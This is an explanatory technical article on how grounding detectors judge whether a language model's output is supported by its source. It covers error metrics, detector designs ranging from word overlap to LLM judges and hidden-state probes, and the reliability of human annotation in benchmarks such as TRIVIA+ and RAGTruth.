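# Calibration and adversarial robustness of grounding detectors for language model outputs

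## What a grounding detector decides and how its errors are counted

Large language models often write from a text they are given. They summarise articles, answer questions from retrieved passages (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) and report database results. Most of what they write follows the text, but some of it departs from the text, for example by adding a date or changing a figure. A grounding detector is a program that looks for such departures. It takes the text, called the source, and the model's output, and returns a score for how far the source supports the output.

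A grounding detector takes a source D and an output y and computes a score s(D, y), with higher scores meaning that the output is more suspect. It flags y when s(D, y) ≥ t, where t is a chosen threshold, and passes it otherwise. Either a small trained classifier or a general language model prompted to act as a judge can do this task. An output is grounded when the source supports every factual claim in it, where a claim is one checkable statement. It is ungrounded when the source contradicts or lacks at least one claim. Much of the literature calls ungrounded content "hallucination", a word that other papers use for any false statement.

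The source can be something other than a document, such as the output of software tools that an AI agent calls. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses an evaluation prompt to check whether an agent's claims match the tool outputs it received, regardless of whether the claims are true.

### Grounded and true

A true statement can be ungrounded. When asked about the film *Toy Story 5*, one model described Pete Docter as the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar. This is true, but the article the model was working from didn't mention his job. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) includes this example, with the correct label "Not Mentioned", in the instructions for TRIVIA+, its benchmark of 3,224 human-labelled answers.

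A false statement can also be grounded. If a source states that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the output repeats it, the output is wrong, but the detector should pass it. Under the TRIVIA+ annotation instructions, an answer that is plainly wrong but faithful to the article likewise counts as supported.

Researchers have disagreed about whether true additions should count against a model. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, considered them acceptable where they improve a summary, and gave the example of a summariser that correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 when the article had not. Their case is weakened by their own data, in which over 90% of the additions that went beyond the article were erroneous, though the share may be quite different for current models. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*,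 a corpus of nearly 18,000 model responses with errors marked by hand, applied a stricter rule. They count an unsourced detail as a hallucination even if it may be true, because models often get details wrong and their knowledge goes out of date. They also tag these cases separately so that others can apply the lenient rule. The strict rule is also easier for a detector to apply, because it requires only D and y, and no knowledge of the world.

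Some papers use "grounded" differently. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools, calls an answer "misgrounded" if it faithfully cites a case from the wrong jurisdiction, although the definition above counts that answer as grounded. In *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (2025), Abbes, Prato and colleagues ask whether a document contains the information needed to answer a question, before any answer is generated. That is a different task, so its accuracy figures don't apply here.

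The definition is less clear for claims that are inferred from the source. Under the TRIVIA+ instructions, the claim that a company handles fulfilment logistics is supported if the source explains that the company will pick, pack and ship products. The judge prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) likewise allows reasonable inferences across several statements but not extrapolation. RAGTruth, however, has a category of "subtle" baseless information that covers inferred details and insights that cannot be verified from the source. Two careful annotators could therefore label the same sentence differently.

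### Contradicted and unsupported claims

A claim can fail by contradicting the source or by lacking support in it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates both with an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the agency rejected the vaccine contradicts the article. A summary saying that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is unsupported, because the article neither confirms nor refutes it. Many papers call contradictions "intrinsic" and unsupported additions "extrinsic".

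A contradiction can be hard to notice when every number in the output also appears in the source. In one RAGTruth example, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30. The model's output gives 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures", which is the source's range for the scan in general.

A detector may catch one kind of failure, such as unsupported additions, and miss another, such as contradictions. The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) hides each word of the output, tries to recover it from the source, and treats words it cannot recover as suspect. In a manual check, it misjudged 12 of 71 words from unsupported additions and 32 of 41 words from contradictions. A likely reason is that the source usually contains a word closely related to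 the contradicting one, so the contradicting word looks recoverable.

The weakness seems specific to that design. Chen and colleagues compared six detectors on TRIVIA+, and all six caught contradicted responses somewhat more often than responses with only unsupported content. A prompted language model, for example, caught 83.2% of the contradicted responses and 74.1% of the unsupported ones. Only one of the six differences was statistically significant, but the test was weak. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of 197 contradicted responses and only 27 unsupported ones. In RAGTruth, unsupported additions are much more common than contradictions, so a detector's overall miss rate on either benchmark depends partly on the benchmark's mix of the two.

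### One claim or the whole response

Annotators can label single claims or whole responses. The usual rule for combining claim labels is strict, and one ungrounded claim makes the whole response ungrounded. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to rank language models. Chen and colleagues do the same, and give the example of a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg. The source supports the date and the description of the battle as the war's turning point. The middle sentence says there were over 50,000 casualties, but the source gives no number, so the whole answer is unfaithful. Sentences that make no factual claim, such as a remark that the answer comes from reading the article, do not affect the label.

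The rule is simple and easy to apply consistently, but *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) acknowledges that it gives the same label to a response with one subtle error and a response full of fabricated claims. It also makes longer responses more likely to be labelled ungrounded. If each claim has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the rest, a response with 20 claims has a 33% chance of being ungrounded (1 − 0.98²⁰).

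Real data show the same gap. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split 916 detector-flagged RAGTruth responses into claims. Of the 6,921 claims they could match to the human annotations, 17% overlapped a marked error, while 81% of the 916 responses were ungrounded. Anyone comparing two detectors needs to know whether each paper counted claims or responses.

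### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are ungrounded, and a detector that produces these invented results:

| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Grounded | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The "positive" class is the thing the detector is looking for, here the ungrounded output. All the common measures come out of the four inner cells:

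| Measure | What it asks | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | What share of ungrounded outputs gets through? | 40 / 200 | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | What share of grounded outputs gets a flag? | 80 / 800 | 10% |
| Recall | What share of ungrounded outputs does the detector catch? | 160 / 200 | 80% |
| Precision | What share of flags is right? | 160 / 240 | 67% |
| F1 | How good are precision and recall together (harmonic mean)? | 2 × 0.667 × 0.8 / (0.667 + 0.8) | 73% |
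| Balanced accuracy | How accurate is the detector, averaged over the two classes? | (80% + 90%) / 2 | 85% |

Plain accuracy is 88%, only 8 points above the 80% that a detector would score by passing everything. That detector's balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

The invented numbers are close to those from a real case. Mulakkayala and colleagues used a detector on 2,700 RAGTruth responses. It caught 740 ungrounded responses and missed 203, a miss rate of 21.5%. It flagged 176 grounded responses and passed 1,581, a false-alarm rate of 10.0%. Its precision was 80.8%, higher than the 67% in the table, because 35% of the responses were ungrounded, compared with 20% in the table.

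Some papers make the grounded output the positive class, which swaps false positives and false negatives. Jacovi and colleagues do this, so the "false positive rate" they report is a miss rate in the terms used here. The choice also changes F1. With grounded as positive, the table above gives 92% instead of 73% for the same detector and the same decisions. The average of the two is the macro-F1, about 83%. Jacovi and colleagues used macro-F1 to choose their prompts.

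They had good reason to avoid plain accuracy, which can hide a judge's failure to catch ungrounded responses. In their tests, one prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, matched the human labels 85% of the time but passed 89% of the ungrounded responses. Its balanced accuracy works out to 55%. The successor benchmark, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), used newer judges, but plain accuracy was still misleading. The most accurate judge on its test set was the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 81%, yet the published precision and recall imply that it passed about 85% of ungrounded responses. The two judges selected for the benchmark were less accurate overall but much better at catching ungrounded responses. By the same calculation, GPT-5 still missed about 32% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 51%, with false-alarm rates of 27% and 17%.

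### Ranking without a threshold

Each figure above belongs to one threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the scores before anyone picks one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ungrounded output gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen grounded one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s_ungrounded > s_grounded) + ½ P(s_ungrounded = s_grounded)

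Suppose two ungrounded outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three grounded ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three grounded scores and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the ungrounded output scores higher in five of the six pairs and AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Squaring every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

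A good AUROC does not mean that a given threshold is a good one, or that a score of 0.7 means a 70% probability. The model that Mulakkayala and colleagues used to check individual claims had an AUROC of 0.881. At their threshold of 0.50, it flagged 2,584 claims, but annotators had marked no error in 1,549 of them, so its precision was 40%.

A judge that answers only yes or no produces just two scores, so its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. This can make it look worse than a detector with graded scores. On TRIVIA+, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an AUROC of 0.766, below the 0.795 of SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with further samples from a model. Claude had the higher F1, at 0.694 compared with 0.675.

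### What detectors are for

Whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm depends on what the system does with flagged answers. If it blocks them, a false alarm withholds a sound answer, while a miss shows the reader an invented statement that they can't easily detect. A summary of a patient's record and a restaurant blurb need different thresholds.

Repairing a flagged response reduces the harm of a false alarm but doesn't eliminate it. Mulakkayala and colleagues split each flagged response into claims and had unsupported claims deleted, replaced with source text or rewritten. Their pipeline edited 83.5% of the 176 flagged responses that the annotators had found clean, and deletion left on average 74.6% of the text in that group. Some of those edits may have removed errors that the annotators overlooked, but there is no way to tell from the data. The pipeline did not edit the 203 responses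 whose errors the detector missed.

When flags go to human reviewers, a false alarm mostly wastes time. At five minutes per flag, the 240 flags in the table above take 20 hours to review, including 6 hours 40 minutes spent on grounded outputs. Nobody reviews the 760 outputs that passed, so the 40 misses among them reach the reader looking as if they had been checked. This favours high recall as long as the reviewers can keep up. On question answering, Yamada and Arase's detector caught 82.7% of hallucinated text at 40.9% precision, whereas LettuceDetect caught 62.1% at 66.9% precision. LettuceDetect has the better F1, but a reviewer with time to spare might well prefer Yamada and Arase's detector.

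Comparisons between language models rely on the rate at which the detector flags each model's outputs, rather than on single verdicts. Suppose model A is ungrounded 5% of the time and model B 10%, and the detector has the error rates in the table. It will flag 13.5% of A's outputs and 17% of B's. B still ranks worse, but its rate now looks only about a quarter higher than A's instead of twice as high, mostly because of false alarms on the many grounded outputs. If the detector's error rates differ between models, the ranking can even reverse. Judges tend to favour their own outputs, which is why Jacovi and colleagues average three judges from different companies. A model can also score well by being vague. Asked why revenue fell, it can reply that the company faced challenges, which is grounded but useless. Both FACTS benchmarks disqualify such replies.

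Error rates also depend on where the inputs come from. A hard natural case is an output from ordinary use that is difficult to judge, like the ultrasound advice. A domain shift is a change in the overall kind of material, such as from news articles to clinical notes. An adversarial input is one that a person or program has written or altered to make the detector decide wrongly.

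## How detectors turn a source and an answer into a score

Some grounding detectors count the words that the source and the answer share, while others run a language model with billions of parameters over both. A score of 0.9 may therefore be a fraction of words, a probability that one sentence follows from another, or the probability that a language model's next word is "Yes". Many public detectors score support, with 1 meaning fully grounded, so subtracting their score from 1 gives the suspicion score s(D, y) defined above.

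A small invented example makes the differences easier to follow:

| Source | Answer |
|---|---|
| The Harbour Museum opened in 1987. | The Harbour Museum opened in 1987. |
| The museum moved to Dock Street in 2004. | The museum moved to Dock Street in 2014. |
| Entry is free on Sundays. | Entry is free on Sundays. |

The only error is the year in the second sentence. The word counts given below for this example are exact, but the model outputs are invented.

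### Word overlap and embedding similarity

The simplest score is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the source. In the museum example, that is 18 of 19 words, or 0.95, so the suspicion score is 0.05. The wrong year affects the score no more than a "the" missing from the source would.

Suppose another answer gets the year right but ends with "Admission costs nothing on Sundays". Of its 19 words, 16 occur in the source, so its suspicion score is 0.16, three times that of the wrong answer. Any threshold that flags the wrong answer therefore also flags this correct one.

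Embedding similarity is less sensitive to wording. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the source vector u and the answer vector v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

With the crudest vectors, which just count words, the museum answer scores 24/25, or 0.96. A trained embedding model would place "admission costs nothing" close to "entry is free", which helps with the paraphrase. But it would also place two texts about the same museum's move close together, even if they gave different years.

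A more basic problem is that cosine similarity is symmetric, but support is not. "I am in California" supports "I am in United States", but not the other way round, and the cosine is the same in both directions. Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model* (HHEM), a trained detector whose model card includes this pair, gives a support score of 0.65 in the first direction and 0.13 in the reverse. Another pair on the card, "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" and "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg", has perfect word overlap, but HHEM gives it a support score of only 0.05.

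Both methods do better on invented additions, which tend to bring in new words. Even so, matching words is a poor way to find errors. Yamada and Arase tested OTAlign, a method that aligns the words of two texts, as a baseline for marking hallucinated text. On question answering, it caught 45.3% of the hallucinated text at 8.9% precision, and on summaries, it caught 34.8% at 4.5% precision.

### Entailment models and how their scores combine

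An entailment model estimates the probability that one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. This is much closer to what a grounding detector has to measure. Early entailment models worked best on short texts, so detectors built on them split both the source and the answer into short pieces.

Call the source chunks c₁ to c_K and the answer sentences a₁ to a_n, and let e_ij be the probability that chunk c_i entails sentence a_j. A sentence needs support from only one place, so its support is the highest value over the chunks:

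support(a_j) = max_i e_ij

The detector then combines the sentences, either by averaging them or by taking the lowest:

S_mean = (1/n) Σ_j max_i e_ij

S_min = min_j max_i e_ij

SummaC (2022) and AlignScore (2023), two influential detectors of this kind, both scored each sentence of the answer against every piece of the source, kept the highest score for each sentence, and averaged those scores. SummaC used single sentences as the pieces of the source, and AlignScore used longer chunks.

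Here are invented entailment probabilities for the museum example:

| | Opened in 1987 | Moved in 2014 | Free on Sundays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Maximum | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

The mean of the bottom row is 0.66 and the minimum is 0.04, which gives suspicion scores of 0.34 and 0.96. With a threshold of 0.5, the mean passes the answer and the minimum flags it. The minimum matches the strict rule that one ungrounded claim makes the whole answer ungrounded. The mean estimates how much of the answer is grounded, so extra grounded sentences can keep an error from being flagged.

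If a detector uses the lowest sentence score as the answer's score, a single mistake by the entailment model is enough to flag a good answer. If the model wrongly scores 5% of supported sentences below the threshold, and these errors are independent, the detector will flag about 40% of fully grounded ten-sentence answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Taking the maximum over chunks also assumes that one chunk holds all the evidence for a sentence. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the evidence is spread across chunks. An answer claims that verified new users can get a single seven-day extension of a free trial. One source sentence limits the extension to the free-trial plan, another limits it to verified new users, and a third, further on, gives the seven days. When the source is split into overlapping two-sentence chunks, no chunk supports the claim, although the whole source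 does.

Their detector has the same structure but uses an LLM judge instead of an entailment model, and labels instead of probabilities. It checks every claim a second time against the full source to recover scattered evidence. On RAGTruth++, a set of 408 RAGTruth responses with more complete annotations, the second check raised recall from 65.5% to 71.8% and barely changed precision. On a larger set that they re-annotated themselves, recall rose and precision fell, leaving F1 at 0.845. Chunk size had a larger effect than the second check. With an overlap of ten sentences, increasing chunks from 15 to 25 sentences raised F1 from 0.743 to 0.840.

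The two approaches also treat conflicting evidence differently. Suppose a news report gives a first count of casualties and corrects it further down. If an answer repeats the first count, taking the maximum score across chunks treats it as fully supported, because one chunk entails it and the others are ignored. In Yu and colleagues' first pass, a contradiction in any chunk overrides support elsewhere. This catches the outdated count but would also flag an answer that gives the corrected one, which is another reason for the second check.

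### Models trained for the task

More recent detectors learn from examples that look like the real task, with longer sources and claims written by language models. *MiniCheck* (2024) had GPT-4 write realistic factual errors, along with claims that a reader can verify only by combining several sentences. A model with 770 million parameters, trained on these examples, matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pools human-labelled fact-checking datasets. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* puts the cost of checking the whole benchmark at up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model. Those prices date from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

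Bespoke Labs trained the larger successor, *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, on only 35,000 examples, 21,000 from an existing adversarial entailment dataset and 14,000 from a language model. It takes a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a single sentence, so the user has to split a longer answer into sentences and combine their scores. Given a document about students studying in a library for their finals, it scores "The students are preparing for an examination" at 0.98 and "The students are on vacation" at 0.01.

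HHEM takes a source and a text of any length and needs no splitting. The open version is 2.1, and Vectara sells a newer one, 2.3, that covers 11 languages. The open version is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, taking about 1.5 seconds for a 2,000-token input. Its default scores are lenient. By Vectara's own figures, it missed 68% of ungrounded summaries and 46% of ungrounded answers to questions in RAGTruth, with false-alarm rates that work out to about 3% and 6%. Its raw score is not a plain probability either, since a sentence that certainly follows from the source in the California example above got only 0.65.

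Granite Guardian is a family of IBM language models trained to answer "Yes" or "No" to questions about many kinds of risk, including harmful content. For grounding, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (*Granite Guardian*, 2025) trained version 3.0 on general entailment data and on incorrect answers written by a language model. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* page lists 4.1 as the current version.

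These detectors take different inputs, and their scores point in different directions:

| Detector | Input | Output | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Document and one sentence | Probability | Supported |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Source and answer | Score from 0 to 1 | Supported |
| Granite Guardian | Source and answer | Yes or no, with a probability | Ungrounded |
| LettuceDetect-large | Source, question and answer | Probability for each token | Unsupported |

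Larger detectors have scored only slightly higher than a much smaller one on TRUE, a collection of older consistency datasets. Padhi and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.873 for MiniCheck-7B and 0.854 for the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3.0. WeCheck, with 0.4 billion parameters, reached 0.850. On LLM-AggreFact, Bespoke Labs claims 77.4% for its model on its *Bespoke MiniCheck* page. Ollama, which distributes Granite Guardian 4.1, lists an average balanced accuracy of 76.0%, or 76.4% when the model reasons before it answers. The companies report these numbers themselves, so a one-point gap is weak evidence that either model is better. The similar scores do suggest that progress on this benchmark has been slow, because the Bespoke model is much older.

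Abbes and colleagues tested how far small models can go on their neighbouring task, deciding whether a document can answer a question before a model writes anything. They fine-tuned encoders, compact models that turn a text into a representation for classification and do not generate text. The encoder takes the document and the question together, and a classifier on top of it gives one of two labels. They used two question-answering datasets (SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA) and two retrieval datasets (TREC-COVID and Touché), and measured accuracy in percent:

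| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | NewsQA | TREC-COVID | Touché |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 90.2 | 88.5 | 75.7 | 79.2 |
| ModernBERT-base, fine-tuned | 86.4 | 89.2 | 75.9 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 81.9 | 79.4 | 73.8 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 91.1 | 92.3 | 75.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 95.5 | 98.1 | 76.1 | 84.9 |

Both encoders beat the prompted Llama model on all four datasets, although Llama is more than 20 times the size of RoBERTa-large. After the same training, Llama did as well or better, so the encoders' lead came mostly from the labelled examples. The paper claims inference costs up to 1,000 times lower, but in its own table of computation per query, Llama 3.1 8B needs only about 15 times as much as RoBERTa-large and about 50 times as much as the encoder that needs the least.

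### Marking the unsupported words

LettuceDetect is an encoder that takes the source, the question and the answer together and estimates, for each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, the probability that the source does not support it. Neighbouring tokens above the threshold form a marked span. In the museum example, a perfect tagger would mark only "2014". The highest token probability can serve as a score for the whole answer, which has the same effect as taking the minimum over sentences.

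The newest model in the family, presented in *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026), instead writes out a list of the unsupported passages. It is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model. On RAGTruth it reached a response-level F1 of 81.8%, compared with 79.2% for the older LettuceDetect-large. On the paper's full test set, which adds code, tool output and structured documents, its span-level F1 was 0.689, compared with 0.642 for an encoder trained on the same data. Because the list contains no graded score, the user cannot move a threshold to trade misses against false alarms.

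Other comparisons of the two types give conflicting results. In *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers based on tool outputs, token taggers beat small generative models at both the span and the response level. Yamada and Arase compared LettuceDetect, a token tagger, with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The tagger's F1 was much higher on question answering (64.4% vs. 39.8%) and slightly lower on summaries (44.6% vs. 47.6%). The choice of data seems to matter at least as much as the choice between a tagger and a generative model.

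Detectors can do badly on material unlike what they learned from, such as code. Kovács and colleagues took real software fixes, inserted small errors into about half of them, and gave the detectors the developer's request and the surrounding code as the source. MiniCheck-7B had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50. Since 50.3% of the answers contained an error, it was flagging nearly everything. HHEM-2.1-Open and Granite Guardian 4.1 caught 86% and 90% of the faulty answers, but their precision implies that they also flagged about 87% and 81% of the correct ones.

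A correct fix contains lines that are not in the source, and most of these detectors treated such lines as invented. The new model reached a response-level F1 of 0.835 on the same answers, but it had an advantage because its training data contained errors inserted by the same procedure.

### LLM judges

A general language model can do the same job without any training. The prompt contains the source, the answer and a definition of "grounded", and the model returns a verdict, a rating or a token probability. The choice affects the score even when the judge has noticed the error. In the museum example, a judge might return these (invented) results:

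- A verdict of "ungrounded" gives a suspicion score of 1.
- A rating of 4 out of 5 for support, because most of the answer is right, gives 0.25 after rescaling.
- A probability of 0.78 for "Yes" and 0.20 for "No", when the question is whether the answer contains anything unsupported, gives 0.78 / 0.98, or 0.80.

The rating behaves like an average of how well the source supports each sentence, whereas a single unsupported sentence tends to make the verdict negative. The token probability is based on the same strict question as the verdict but provides a graded score, so it is the most useful of the three for ranking outputs.

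To compute it, the detector looks at the model's probabilities for its next token. The same word can appear in several forms, such as "Yes" and "yes", so Padhi and colleagues add up the variants among the k most likely tokens:

s = Σ p(yes variants) / (Σ p(yes variants) + Σ p(no variants))

A token probability is the probability that the model will produce a certain word after a certain prompt. It isn't necessarily the probability that the answer is ungrounded, and it can change when the prompt changes. Abbes and colleagues tried 20 prompts per type of task and found that accuracy depended heavily on the wording, especially for smaller models. Some commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, so their users get only verdicts and ratings.

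Judges have a clear advantage on subtle errors in prose. On RAGTruth++, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a single prompt with the whole source and answer. It reached an F1 of 0.727, compared with 0.424 for Vectara's commercial HHEM and 0.371 for LettuceDetect. Their full pipeline, which splits the answer into claims, reached 0.776. The single prompt accounts for most of the 83% improvement they report over the best baseline. Splitting helped more with locating the error, raising the span-level F1 from 0.081 to 0.404. The older detectors' thresholds explain part of their deficit. At its recommended setting, HHEM made no false alarms but caught only 27% of the ungrounded answers, so a stricter setting might have improved its F1.

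Using a stronger model as the judge does not always improve detection. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, F1 rose to 0.887 on RAGTruth++ but fell from 0.845 to 0.795 on their larger set, where recall rose to 99.2% and precision dropped to 66.3%. On code, even Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter judge, reached a span-level F1 of only 0.22, partly because it often marked correct new code as fabricated. A judge may also rely on its prior knowledge of the subject instead of the source.

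One remedy is to show the judge examples of errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* gives its judge a pool of human-annotated hallucinations and reports that this substantially improves the judge's evaluations. Researchers at Vectara built the judge because of the limitations of existing detectors, and based an enhanced version of their hallucination leaderboard on it. The original leaderboard uses HHEM.

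### Probes on the hidden states of another model

Each layer of a language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token in the text it processes. A probe is a simple classifier that makes predictions from these vectors. Earlier hallucination probes used the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so they needed retraining for each new model and didn't work for models behind a closed service. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) instead uses the hidden states of a separate model, the observer, which processes the source, the question and the finished answer once without generating any text.

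The probe takes the hidden states from a layer near the middle of the observer and averages them over the answer's tokens. It rescales the resulting vector h, reduces it to 512 dimensions, and applies logistic regression. These steps combine into one formula:

P(ungrounded) = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are fitted to labelled examples. Rathmayr and colleagues fitted them on 15,090 RAGTruth responses and tested the probe on another 2,700, of which 34.9% were ungrounded:

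| Method | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (770M) | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted as a judge | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| 14B probe averaged with LettuceDetect-large | 0.924 | 0.820 |

The paper reports that asking the observer model whether an answer is supported works much worse than using a probe to read its hidden states. In the prompted method, each of four models is asked whether any part of the response is unsupported, and its probability of "Yes" is the score. The probe on the same model had an AUROC at least 0.166 higher in every case (95% interval for the smallest gap: 0.146 to 0.186). For Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 0.470, because the prompted model's AUROC was 0.418, which is worse than chance.

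This comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled responses from the same benchmark, while the judge got one untuned prompt and no examples. The paper calls the judge's figures a lower bound. Its other experiments suggest that training on the benchmark's labels explains much of the gap. When probes were trained instead on labels for whether an answer to a question was correct, without any source, their AUROC on RAGTruth was only 0.642 to 0.723. The prompted Qwen models reached 0.661 to 0.728 with no training. Those probes also differed in other ways, such as lower numerical precision, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

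A fairer test would fine-tune the observer on the same labels and then use its written verdict. The 2-billion-parameter model from Kovács and colleagues comes close to this, and its F1 of 0.818 on the RAGTruth test set is higher than the best probe's 0.763. The hidden states contain usable information about grounding, but the paper doesn't show that a trained model's written verdict would fail to reflect it.

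LettuceDetect is a better baseline because it was trained on the same RAGTruth data. The 14B probe beats it by 0.030 AUROC, with the largest lead on summaries (0.838 to 0.746), but has a lower F1 at the default threshold. The two make partly different mistakes, and averaging their scores beats either alone. The averaging weights were chosen on the test data, which hardly affected AUROC but added 0.016 to the F1.

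MiniCheck's AUROC of 0.663 may understate what it can do, because the paper describes one judgment per response, whereas Bespoke Labs tells users to split an answer into sentences first. That score is also no better than using response length alone, which gives an AUROC of 0.664 on this test set. The probe does not depend much on length, since its AUROC is still 0.881 among responses of similar length. It may have picked up other features that correlate with errors in RAGTruth, which the paper does not rule out.

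A probe gives one number for the whole answer, so it cannot locate a specific error such as a wrong year. It also works only with the observer it was fitted on, run under the same conditions. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally loaded the observer at a different numerical precision, AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16. Changing the model that wrote the answers had a much smaller effect. Leaving one of the six RAGTruth models out of the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02, but all six date from 2023, so this may not hold for newer models.

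## Labelled examples and the errors in their labels

Developers of grounding detectors use labelled examples to train a detector, to turn its scores into probabilities, to choose a threshold and to measure its errors. Each example consists of a source, an output and a label of grounded or ungrounded. A wrong label in the test set makes a correct decision count as an error, or the reverse. Labels can come from human annotators, a language model, a formula that compares words, or the way someone constructed the example, and each of these methods produces its own kind of mistake.

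### How annotators label an answer

Chen and colleagues at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University built TRIVIA+ from five public question-answering datasets and documented the labelling in detail. Each item has a source, a question and an answer from one of three models: Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, and a commercial model from 2024 that they could not name for legal reasons. To get plenty of ungrounded answers without asking a model to make them up, they kept the questions on which the commercial model's answer scored below 0.1 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and collected the other two models' answers to the same questions.

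Of the 3,224 answers, 1,123 (35%) were ungrounded. That share depends on the filter and the choice of questions, so it is not an estimate of how often these models give ungrounded answers in ordinary use. About 60% of the ungrounded answers come from one of the five datasets, DROP, whose questions require several steps of reasoning over a paragraph.

Eighteen annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (making no relevant claim). After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. Where two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. With two possible labels and independent mistakes, agreement should do slightly better than that:

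0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 0.92

The small shortfall suggests that annotators tend to misjudge the same sentences.

Two annotators labelled each sentence in the first third of the data. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two did, for a total of six. This procedure gives disputed sentences more annotators, but a sentence gets no further check once the first two agree. If the 89% figure also held in the real task, about one in nine of the labels those two agreed on was wrong.

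For the rest of the data, the researchers removed the weakest annotators and had three people label every item. To find the weakest, they used a model that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. It estimates each annotator's error rates without knowing the correct labels. Let p_k be the share of sentences whose true label is k, and let π_a(l | k) be the probability that annotator a answers l when the truth is k. The probability that a sentence's true label is k, given everyone's answers l_a, is then

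P(k | answers) ∝ p_k × Π_a π_a(l_a | k)

The procedure takes the majority vote as its first guess at the true labels and estimates each annotator's error rates against that guess. It then uses the formula to update the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

Suppose 35% of sentences are unsupported. An annotator who is right 90% of the time calls a sentence unsupported, and two who are right 60% of the time call it supported. The weights are 0.35 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.050 for "unsupported" and 0.65 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.023 for "supported". The probability that the sentence is unsupported is therefore 68%, although the annotators voted two to one for "supported". Chen and colleagues used the model only to filter annotators, and chose the labels by majority vote. The model assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently, so it can't detect an error that nearly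 everyone overlooks.

Finally, each answer takes the strictest label among its sentences. From strictest to least strict, the labels are "contradicted", "not mentioned" and "supported". A fully grounded answer therefore gets the wrong label if even one of its sentences is mislabelled.

Agreement on TRIVIA+ was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 on the cases with three independent votes. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It equals (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 55% agreement, a kappa of 0.46 corresponds to an observed agreement of about 76%.

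Chen and colleagues conclude from their detectors' F1 scores, all below 0.7, that there is ample room for improvement. There may be less room than they conclude, because even a perfect detector would lose points wherever the human label is wrong. They do not estimate how many of the final labels are wrong.

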